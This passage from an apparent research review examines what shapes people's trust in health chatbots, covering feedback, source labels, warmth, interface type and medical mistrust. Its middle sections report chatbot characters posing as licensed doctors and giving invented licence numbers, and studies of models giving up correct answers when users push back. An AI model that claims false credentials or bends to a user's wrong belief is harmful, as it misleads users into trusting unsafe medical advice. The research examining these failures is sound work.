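In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation switched answers 95% of the time if their adviser had been reliable and 61% if it had been unreliable. Those who never saw the correct answers switched 90% of the time with the reliable adviser and 89% with the unreliable one, even though the unreliable adviser had given four wrong answers in a row.

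The third experiment made persuasion harder by using a fifth question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The researchers also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas they had run the first two experiments at different times. With feedback, 67% of participants followed the reliable adviser and 21% followed the unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

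The fifth piece of advice was always wrong in this experiment, so the 67% gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of participants who received no feedback. Learning that an adviser had been right four times out of four brought people's trust into line with its record, but also seems to have made them more likely to accept its first mistake.

Even without feedback, participants could partly tell good arguments from bad. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, which also covered questions they felt confident about, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong (a d' of about 0.9). Other participants got a one-line answer without discussion, and they accepted right answers no more often than wrong ones (25% and 32%). Discussing the question seems to have helped people judge it. But when participants were unsure of their own answers,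 as in the fifth conversations of the first two experiments, true arguments persuaded them no more often than false ones. The same is probably true of someone with an unfamiliar symptom.

In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, one-line answers changed people's minds 17% of the time on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. This difference may help explain why people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who saw only a label or a probability, so often rejected correct advice. A health chatbot that argues for its advice may therefore produce less underreliance and more overreliance than the older decision aids did.

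People's trust in the model was high from the start. In a fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and adults from an online panel, 83% of disagreements involving the model in the first conversation ended in its favor, compared with 50% for human advisers. Across the experiments, feedback lowered trust in poor advisers more than it raised trust in good ones. If users of health chatbots start out equally trusting, a lack of feedback would mostly leave excessive trust uncorrected.

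Real health chatbots are not instructed to argue for wrong answers, and they are rarely always right or always wrong, so users would learn their reliability more slowly even if they found out whether every answer was correct. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and its user eventually learns the truth about one answer in ten, she will discover roughly one error per hundred questions, or about one every two years if she asks a question a week.

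Users get more feedback on a chatbot's accuracy in some situations than in others. In KFF's March poll, 28% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. At the appointment, they can compare the chatbot's explanation with the provider's. Someone who decides not to see a doctor cannot make that comparison. KFF found that 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults.

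### What people judge by instead

Someone with little medical knowledge and no feedback on whether a chatbot's advice was right has to judge it by the answer itself. In Pasquini and colleagues' survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that the people they get health information from are easy to understand, and 75% said the same about having medical training. A chatbot has no medical training, but 41% of the people who got health information from one found it extremely or very easy to understand.

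Clarity helps people tell good advice from bad only if wrong answers are less clear. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their understanding of GPT-3's high-accuracy replies at 4.58 out of 5 and of its low-accuracy replies at 4.48, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' replies. The researchers also found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty. Participants who judged replies by how well they understood them would have preferred GPT-3 to the doctors, but could hardly have told its accurate replies from its inaccurate ones.

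People may not know which qualities sway them. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 caregivers to rate GPT-4o's answers about common childhood infections. The caregivers said accuracy and credibility mattered most, but their overall satisfaction was most strongly associated with how useful they found the answers, followed by how thorough they found them. Each one-step rise in perceived usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by about 2.5, and each one-step rise in thoroughness multiplied them by about 2.2.

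Caregivers may still have cared about accuracy despite these results. If nearly all the answers seemed accurate to them, accuracy could not explain why they liked some more than others. "Accuracy" in this study meant how correct an answer seemed, since the caregivers had no independent way to check. The breadth of topics an answer covered had no significant association with satisfaction, and many caregivers complained that answers were too long. They preferred practical guidance with clear reasoning and credible references.

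Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing a participant's mind in the conversations they analysed, even though it gives no information about whether an answer is right.

People also judge advice by whether it fits what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol and about chest discomfort. Some read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat. Others read accurate but counterintuitive advice, such as keeping full-fat dairy and eating fewer carbohydrates. On a five-point credibility scale, the intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and the counterintuitive advice 3.12 (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*). That gap was about as large as the one between advice attributed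 to a human nurse and to an AI.

The gap was wider for chest discomfort, where the stakes were higher. But in that scenario, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, so participants may have preferred the intuitive advice because it was safer as well as more familiar.

Landrum told Dolan that the study had not tested whether people can tell when AI medical advice is right or wrong. But the study does suggest how people could misjudge it in either direction. They may believe a chatbot that wrongly tells the man on warfarin he can take ibuprofen, because many people think ibuprofen is harmless, and they may doubt correct advice not to stop warfarin over a nosebleed.

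## Labels and professional personas

People who cannot check an answer can still consider who gave it. A source label, such as "AI" or "doctor", identifies who or what produced the advice. A persona can include a professional title, as in "Dr Sarah". In experiments on labels and personas, researchers keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source, so any difference in trust does not come from a difference in accuracy.

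The "AI" label could either lower or raise users' trust in health advice. People may show algorithm aversion, which means they trust advice less once they learn that a machine produced it. They may feel that a machine can't care about them, or that it will overlook whatever is unusual about their case. But people may also apply what the communication researchers Sundar and Kim call the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people because they follow fixed procedures and have no feelings or interests. If people apply it to health advice, the label should raise their trust.

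### The same advice under different labels

An early large test supported the first expectation. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people four short exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A third read that a physician had written the replies, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together. In fact, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote all the replies, and a physician edited and checked them.

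People rated replies labeled "AI" as slightly less reliable and less empathetic than replies labeled as a physician's, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the physician group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label did not change how easy people found the replies to understand, so they weren't simply rating the "AI" replies lower on everything.

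Reis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,230 people representative of the UK population and also asked how willing they would be to follow the advice. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower when the label mentioned AI. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. About as many saved the link to the AI (18.5%) as to the physician (19.3%). Saving a link takes little effort and may reflect curiosity, but the result suggests that people can rate a source lower and still be ready to try it.

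A physician's involvement did not remove the penalty, as people in both experiments rated advice from a physician and an AI together about the same as advice from an AI alone. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar penalty for the doctors themselves. Its 1,276 participants rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 points on average when AI was not mentioned and 3.66 when the doctor used it only for administration. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32. Using AI for paperwork has little bearing on the quality of a doctor's diagnoses, so at least part of the penalty is probably not a judgment about accuracy.

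Landrum and colleagues still found a preference for humans in a US experiment run in July 2025. They attributed the same advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The gap was narrower when they rated whether the patient should take the advice (3.36, 3.20 and 3.22 on a four-point scale).

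Labels probably matter less in ordinary use than in these experiments. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from their second experiment for naming the wrong source at the end, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who failed a similar check. Both studies' results therefore describe people who had noticed the label.

The advice was also medically accurate in both studies, so readers who were less willing to follow it because of the "AI" label were moving toward underreliance. Neither study can show whether the label would have helped anyone reject a wrong answer, which is the main reason a cautious designer would use one.

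### Whether people think machines are more objective

Researchers in Germany expected the machine heuristic to lead people to trust a chatbot more than a human scientist. In February 2024, they showed 1,059 adults information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Half the participants saw all the information at once, under headings. The other half saw it appear bit by bit, as in a live chat, with typing indicators.

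Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 and 5.11 out of 7), a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also rated the scientist's information as more credible, but by a smaller margin (5.38 and 4.96). They thought the scientist was more objective, and in the researchers' statistical model this accounted for most of the gap in trust and all of the gap in credibility. The machine heuristic may therefore be correct that people trust sources they consider objective, but incorrect that they consider machines more objective than people.

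Even that is uncertain, because ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related that both may reflect one general impression. In Ventura and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of a skin classifier's trustworthiness and accuracy were also closely related.

Participants considered the information more objective when it appeared as a live chat, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. The effect was about as large as that of replacing the chatbot with the scientist. They also found the source more trustworthy and the information more credible in the live chat. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected a lively chat to make the source seem more human and so less neutral. The typing signals in a live chat are not evidence of whether sunscreen is safe, and nearly every health chatbot has them.

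Landrum and colleagues tested for the machine heuristic in a morally sensitive case, a woman deciding whether to freeze her eggs. They predicted that advice from an AI would seem less politically biased than the same advice from a nurse, but the source made no significant difference. The typical participant saw no political bias in the advice, which left little room for a difference between the two sources.

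Landrum and colleagues did find that one group, people sceptical about medicine, thought more highly of the AI nurse. The more strongly participants agreed with statements measuring this scepticism, such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", the more competent they considered the nurse. The researchers suggest that an AI may appeal to these people because it doesn't visibly belong to the medical institutions they doubt.

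The correlation was only 0.18, so scepticism explained about 3% of the variation in the ratings. For ChatGPT, the correlation was close to zero (−0.04), although people who believe that machines are objective should rate ChatGPT higher too. The analysis was also exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before it is used to design chatbots.

Current evidence suggests that people who know advice came from an AI rate it lower than people who judge the same words from a human professional. People do not seem to dislike the wording itself, since Shekar and colleagues' participants, who did not know the source, rated GPT-3's replies above those of doctors. The evidence for the machine heuristic in health advice is much weaker, and the best of it concerns people who already doubt doctors.

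### Doctor, nurse or nursing student

Designers can give a chatbot a professional title while still disclosing that it is a chatbot. Other personas may present it as a health department's representative or just give it a friendly manner, but a title is a specific claim about competence.

In *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) tested three chatbot personas with 71 students at Clemson University in South Carolina. Each student had up to 15 minutes to ask the chatbot about blood pressure. It introduced itself as Dr Sarah, Nurse Sarah or Nursing Student Sarah, and used either technical or plain language. A researcher in another room chose its replies from a prepared list, so the students could get the same information whatever the persona.

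Calling the chatbot Dr Sarah rather than Nurse Sarah had no significant effect on trust, but the study was unlikely to detect one. Only 9 of the 71 students said they did not trust the chatbot, so a title had little room to increase trust. The odds of trusting Dr Sarah were 0.86 times the odds of trusting Nurse Sarah, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 4.95. This interval is wide enough to include both a large decrease and a large increase in the odds of trust.

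Students found Nursing Student Sarah less usable than Nurse Sarah, although the two chatbots worked identically. But most students seem to have paid little attention to the persona. Only four greeted Sarah or addressed her personally at the start, and many typed phrases as they would into a search engine.

A chatbot's choice of language can help users learn more without making them trust it more. The students took a test on blood pressure before and after the chat. Those who received technical language had 2.7 times the odds of a large improvement, but they were no more likely to trust the chatbot. All of them were university students, and technical language might well have the opposite effect on people who find reading harder.

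Landrum and colleagues' comparison of the AI nurse with ChatGPT is a better test of a title, because about 500 people rated each one. Each participant saw only one chatbot and read either that the AI nurse was custom-trained to simulate a health professional or that ChatGPT was not built for clinical use. They rated the two almost equally competent, with the AI nurse at 4.82 out of 7 and ChatGPT at 4.88. The difference in training may have been easy to overlook without seeing both descriptions, and ChatGPT also benefited from being familiar.

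A chatbot's professional title may matter more to some users than to others. For example, researchers have tested a doctor persona with Black women, whose experiences of medicine may affect how they interpret the title.

### What a title says about accuracy

A human doctor's title is informative because it takes years to earn and the state can take it away. Gretchen Chapman, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* (2026) that people rely on cues like this when they can't examine someone's qualifications. She says the cues are often reliable but can be imitated. A chatbot has a title because someone typed it in, so the title doesn't show that the chatbot passed an exam or that anyone will hold it accountable for a mistake.

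A truthful source label carries some information because it separates one source from another. ICT&health also describes a Pennsylvania State University study in which chatbots answered 212 health queries with 76% accuracy, an error rate roughly double that of physicians. If those figures are right, a user who reads 100 answers from each source would get about 76 right answers from the chatbot and 88 from doctors, but she couldn't tell from the labels which answers in either set were right.

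If she ignores the labels and follows 85% of all the answers, she follows about 139 right answers and 31 wrong ones. If the labels lead her to follow 90% of the doctors' answers and 80% of the chatbot's, she follows 140 right answers and 30 wrong ones, an improvement of less than one answer in 200. She can learn from the labels which source is better on average, but not which 24 of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

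A persona doesn't achieve even that much if the same chatbot gives the same answers under every title. If she follows 90% of Dr Sarah's answers and 80% of Nursing Student Sarah's, 76% of the answers she follows will be right in both cases. The doctor's title has only lowered her threshold. (Telling a language model to act as a doctor may also change what it writes, but the user can't learn from the title whether the answers got better or worse.)

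### Users who think the bot is a person

The experiments with titles involved people who mostly knew they were using a chatbot. A title could have a larger effect when users aren't sure. In Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 92 American women texted about heart attacks with a program called HeartBot, which gave its name at the start but never explicitly said it was an AI. When the researchers asked whether they had texted with a human or an artificial agent, 31 of the women, about a third, said a human.

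HeartBot was a scripted program, with messages its developers had written by hand in 2023 or earlier. Yet people who mistook it for a human were about as likely to have used a chatbot before (55%) as those who identified it correctly (59%). Age and education made no significant difference either.

Only the perceived humanness of the messages predicted whether women mistook HeartBot for a human. Each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds by about 2.4. It isn't clear which caused which, because women who believed they were texting a person would naturally have rated the messages as more human. The women also answered the survey four to six weeks after the conversation, and research staff had contacted them earlier, so some may have misremembered who they had been texting.

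Suzuki and colleagues did not measure trust, and the women who took HeartBot for a human did not rate its messages as significantly more effective. The likely effect on trust therefore has to be inferred from the label experiments. Reis and colleagues found that people were somewhat more willing to follow advice they believed came from a physician. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a member of the clinic's staff could likewise be more willing to follow its advice. She might also assume that a staff member will notice if she sounds unwell, and so not call anyone else.

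Suzuki and colleagues recommend that health chatbots state explicitly, and more than once, that they are chatbots. This would correct false beliefs about who is answering, which users have good reason to want regardless of the effect on their trust. But like a blanket warning, it would not help them spot the chatbot's errors. Judging by the label experiments, it would also make them slightly less willing to follow good advice.

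### False credentials

The clearest case of a misleading title is a character called Emilie on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters and talk to them. Pennsylvania sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) centres on Emilie, whose profile described her as a "Doctor of psychiatry" and the user as her patient. Users had had about 45,500 interactions with the character by mid-April.

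A state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she replied that this was within her remit as a doctor. She said she had studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. The investigator then asked whether she had a licence in Pennsylvania. She said yes and gave him an invalid licence number.

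The state argues that this breaks its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence from using a medical title or otherwise presenting themselves as authorised to practise. The act does not require the state to show that anyone was harmed. Governor Shapiro's office says the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

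Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries disclaimers (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026). This is a reasonable point about users who came for a story, and the complaint gives no evidence of how many people believed Emilie. But someone who describes real symptoms to a fictional psychiatrist may still act on what she says. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that the authorities are now examining whether such disclaimers work.

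White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that, like Emilie, characters on five other companion and role-playing sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter asked. The reporter had sometimes written the description that made the character a doctor, so the findings show what the programs will say when prompted, but not how often they mislead users who never asked for a doctor.

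A chatbot can produce a licence number as easily as any other text, so asking for one is not the check it would be with a human, though it feels like one. An invented number should fail when someone looks it up in the state's register, but a worried user may not do so. A real doctor's number is worse, because a user who looked it up would find a genuine licence and come away more confident. According to a headline from the television station WNEP, listed in a later Shapiro Administration press release, a chatbot gave reporters the licence number of an actual doctor.

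Pennsylvania is applying a general law on who may practise medicine, so it has to persuade the court that a company practises medicine when its software identifies itself as a doctor. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is specific to AI. It prohibits terms in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it against the companies that develop or deploy the system.

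Rules against false credentials matter because such claims can lead users to believe that a human doctor is answering, and belief in a human professional raised trust in the label experiments. Emilie, for example, claimed a medical school, a career and a licence. Calling a chatbot a nurse or a doctor did little for trust in the persona experiments, but those chatbots did not claim to be people. The rules also keep the title "doctor" useful elsewhere, since patients would learn less from seeing it on a clinic's website if any program could use it.

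Other states have gone further and restricted what chatbots may do, however they are labeled. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Pennsylvania's governor has proposed a milder measure that would require companies to periodically remind users of companion bots that they are not talking to a human.

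A ban on false credentials does not apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice without claiming to have credentials. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes a case in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. If that argument succeeds, companies could be liable for the advice itself, even when their chatbots never claim to be doctors.

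## Warmth, human-likeness and the choice of text, voice or avatar

A professional title is a claim about who is answering. Designers can also make a chatbot seem more human without claiming anything, by giving it a friendly manner, a voice or a face, or by having it respond to what the user has said about herself. Researchers often group these features under anthropomorphism, seeing human qualities in things that aren't human. But the features probably affect different beliefs about the chatbot. A warm manner should mainly suggest goodwill. A voice or a body makes the chatbot seem more present, and designers can dress the body to suggest competence. A reply that fits the user's situation could suggest both goodwill and competence, because the chatbot seems to care about her and know her case.

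### The same answers in a friendlier tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, changed a chatbot's tone without changing its facts. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right about half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw warm ones that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

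None of the questions was about health. One asked which country has the most forest per person, and another asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A wrong answer cost participants ten pence at most, so they had far less reason to worry or to check the advice than someone asking about their own chest pain.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it (a factor of 2.1, p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when other sources contradict it and they feel unsure. But warmth also raised the odds of agreeing with right answers, by a factor of 1.9. Although that result narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.057), the two factors are too close to tell apart in a study of this size. A simpler explanation is that warmth made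 people more willing to accept any answer, with little change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Warmth had no significant effect on participants' overall accuracy. When a chatbot is right half the time, people who accept more of its answers gain about as much accuracy from the right ones as they lose from the wrong ones. If the chatbot were right more often, a warm tone could make users more accurate overall while still leading more of them to accept its wrong answers.

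The two versions also differed only modestly in warmth. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66, so even the neutral version seemed fairly friendly. Only seven people mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided what to trust, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to whether participants checked its answers. Checking depended mainly on the person, as 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

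People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check other sources. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had caught the chatbot in three mistakes would probably have reported less trust than she started with, so checking may have lowered trust and produced some of the link.

Checking other sources did not reliably help, either. People who opened more web pages, not counting AI tools, were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which web sources disagree. People who tended to consult a second AI tool did better, though they may also have differed in other ways.

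### Training a model to be warm

Yazan and colleagues prepared the answers in advance, so they could hold the facts constant. A company that trains its model to be friendlier may also change the facts in the model's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions.

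On medical exam questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. Across four sets of questions, the average increase was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. That last result is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot would be more likely to approve ibuprofen for the man on warfarin if he first said he thought it was safe.

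Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. After this training, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than before to 13 points lower. The researchers conclude that warmth probably caused the warm models' extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the comparison should be with models trained on the same conversations with no change of tone, and they made it with three small models. The table gives the percentage of medical exam questions each version got right.

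| Model | Before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Neutral training lowered the models' exam scores about as much as warm training did, and a second set of medical questions showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the rambling, many-sided conversations used for training and the short factual questions on the test. When they trained the models on material closer to the test questions, warm training changed the exam scores by no more than two points.

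Both teams' findings may hold for the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, while the cold-style comparison used larger models. The smallest model Ibrahim and colleagues trained was the only one to lose general knowledge after warm training, which suggests that small models are easier to damage.

The dispute is less settled for sycophancy. Shi and colleagues used a separate sycophancy test instead of repeating the one in which users add a wrong belief to a factual question. Their models failed more than 90% of the items on the separate test before any extra training, so warmth could not lower the scores much further.

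Simply instructing a model to be warm can also lower its accuracy, and training damage can't explain that loss because the instruction involves no training. Shi and colleagues found that such an instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, although it raised its maths score from 39% to 65%. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report in an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, that instructions caused smaller and less consistent losses than training did. A warm tone can evidently make medical answers worse, but the size of the effect varies so much that designers would need to test their own model.

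For users, the extra errors could matter more than the extra trust. In the earlier invented example, User A followed 16 of a chatbot's 20 wrong answers when she saw no warning. If a warm tone doubled her odds of following any answer, she would follow about 18. If warm training instead added nine wrong answers per hundred and her habits stayed the same, she would follow about 23. With both changes, she would follow about 26.

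The balance is different for a more cautious user. After the blanket warning, User A followed only 6 of the 20 wrong answers. Either change alone would raise that number to about 9, and both together would raise it to about 13.

### Text, a speaker or a robot

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, connected GPT-4 to a chat page, an Amazon Echo smart speaker and a home-made robot with a speaker inside. Sixteen people from the researchers' institute used each one to look up three health questions and rated their trust in the information. Text scored highest, but only the gap between text and the robot was significant (p = 0.024), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The gap between text and the smart speaker could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.63).

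In interviews, participants gave practical reasons for preferring text. They were used to it, found reading easier than listening, and could look back at an earlier point before asking the next question. Several found long numbered answers hard to follow by ear. The researchers presented the answers the same way on all three devices, so the speaker and the robot read out answers better suited to a screen. Answers written for listening might have narrowed the gap between text and the two spoken versions.

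*Trust perception in multimodal user interfaces*, a follow-up with 20 participants, also found that trust differed significantly between text, speech and an embodied agent. The two studies may share some participants, because the first, *Trust by Interface*, reports a sample of 16 but quotes participants numbered as high as 20.

An avatar is an animated figure on a screen that gives a chatbot a body. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, tested one developed by a Dutch university and hospital. It looks like a nurse in the hospital's uniform, uses the hospital's brochures to answer spoken questions, and has subtitles. The researchers asked 165 people over 40 in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States to watch two videos of just over a minute each. Viewers imagined themselves first as a patient awaiting a hip replacement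 and then as a relative of someone with delirium, but none used the avatar.

Their trust averaged 3.9 out of 6 as the patient and 4.3 as the relative. They then rated how much five features contributed to it:

| Feature | Contribution to trust (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Answer shown as text on screen | 4.4 |
| Hospital setting in the background | 4.0 |
| Information from hospital brochures | 3.9 |
| Hospital logo | 3.5 |
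| Nurse's uniform | 3.4 |

Every viewer saw all five features, so the ratings record what people thought had influenced them. People can be wrong about this, as the caregivers who rated GPT-4o's answers about childhood infections may have been. Testing the text's effect would require removing it for half the viewers. The text may also have scored well simply because it helped people who couldn't hear the avatar clearly.

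The viewers didn't find the avatar very human. They rated it 1.9 out of 6 for social presence (the sense of being with a social being) and 1.5 for emotional intelligence, so their moderate trust probably had little to do with how human it seemed.

Adding a virtual human to a voice did not raise trust in a study of mental-health peer support either. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human. The gap is small compared with how much individual ratings varied, so it is weak evidence that the virtual human lowered trust.

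These results give designers little reason to expect that adding a body will raise trust, although a better robot or avatar might do more. The robot in *Trust by Interface*, for example, couldn't move its body. The results are also limited to trust ratings. Unlike Yazan and colleagues, these researchers didn't test whether people followed wrong answers, so a preference for text could mean more trust in good advice, bad advice or both.

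Text could still help people catch errors because it stays on the screen. The man with the bad back can reread a written answer about ibuprofen, copy the drug names into a search or show the answer to a pharmacist. With a spoken answer, he has to remember what he heard. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the answers and recording how often people check them in each format.

### Adapting to the person

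Whether adaptation improves an answer depends on what the chatbot adapts to. If the man mentions his warfarin, a chatbot that takes it into account will give better advice about ibuprofen. Its advice will be worse if it lets his stated wish to take ibuprofen influence its conclusion. Either kind of adaptation might make him feel that the chatbot understands his situation.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can respond to a user's feelings without giving in to the user's views. One program played the user for five messages, and another scored the transcript separately for sycophancy and for coldness, meaning a failure to acknowledge or respect what the user had shared. The researchers ran eight models through 500 scenarios in six areas of life, including one that combined health, finance and law.

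With an ordinary instruction, the models were sycophantic in between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios designed to provoke it. Their most common failure was to abandon a sound position because the user kept insisting. Almost all of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. For example, a patient who asks about ibuprofen might get the right answer at first, but the model might abandon it if the patient argues.

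An instruction to put accuracy first made the models less sycophantic but often colder. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its coldness rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third instruction, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy rate to 25% with almost no coldness. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

Warmth and sycophancy can therefore be largely separated, at least in these tests. The percentages probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary conversations, because the researchers built scenarios in pairs and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (one of the eight models) failed only one of a pair, kept the one it failed. They also tuned the third instruction to their own scoring rules. The experiment had no human users, so it could not test whether people trust a kind but firm chatbot as much as one that gives in.

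Designers can also match a chatbot's tone to the topic. Shi and colleagues trained models to be professional about medicine, warm in emotional support and firm when users pressed them to agree. These models scored 7 to 29 points higher on a test of honesty than models trained to be warm about everything, but 2 to 4 points lower on medical exam questions. Their professional tone might still lead users to think their medical answers were more accurate.

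### Mental-health conversations

People may judge a chatbot differently when they want support than when they want facts. Zhou and colleagues asked how comfortable people were relying on a language model compared with web search for several health tasks. Emotional companionship was the only task for which participants consistently preferred the language model, and medical questions came last. Search engines offer little companionship, which may partly explain that preference.

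The peer-support study found only small differences in trust between models designed for different purposes. Participants gave a specialised model called EmoCBT 7.45 out of 10 and a generic one 7.1. Like the ratings for text and speech, these scores measure only trust, not whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

People who talk to a chatbot for company can end up asking it medical questions. For example, someone who has been telling it how low she feels may ask whether she can stop taking her antidepressant. By then, her trust may depend on how kindly it has responded, which is little evidence of whether its answer about the drug is right.

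Emotional messages can also make the answer less accurate. When Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering. In the warmth-training study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users' sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm models and their originals more than any other emotion or social cue. If newer models share this weakness, a distressed user would be more likely to get a wrong answer just when the chatbot's warmth had made them more willing to accept it.

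## Race, age and mistrust of medicine

Users already have opinions about medicine before a chatbot's tone, title or voice affects them. A person whose doctors have dismissed her pain may trust the same friendly answer differently from someone whose doctors have listened to her. Most of the research on this concerns Black Americans, and much of it uses the public health concept of medical mistrust.

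### Mistrust is more than low trust

*Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) defines medical mistrust as the belief that health providers or institutions act against one's interests. This differs from low trust, which may only be doubt that a doctor knows enough about the patient's illness. A patient with medical mistrust suspects that the doctor is serving someone else, or cares less about people like her. Evidence of the doctor's skill may not reassure her, because a skilled doctor can also act against her interests.

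In the United States, the best-known source of this mistrust is the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service monitored Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became widely available. Baseman and colleagues describe the study as part of a longer pattern in which doctors experimented on enslaved people and later sterilised Black women without their consent. Hospitals began to desegregate widely only after Medicare and Medicaid were created in 1965 and made it expensive to stay segregated. Treatment is still unequal. For example, Black patients with diabetes are more likely than others to have a limb amputated instead of saved.

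### Whether mistrust of doctors makes AI more attractive

People who mistrust doctors might welcome a program as an alternative, or they might see it as another product of the same institutions. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 187 Americans, 45% of them Black and the rest white. Participants completed a 12-item mistrust scale, which covered, for example, whether doctors have the best interests of the participant's ethnic group in mind. A week later, they imagined sending photos of their skin for cancer screening. Half read that a physician would examine the photos, and half read the same description with an AI instead.

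Lee and Rich then split the participants at the median mistrust score. The table shows each group's average trust in the screening, out of 7.

| Participants | Physician | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mistrust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| Higher mistrust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

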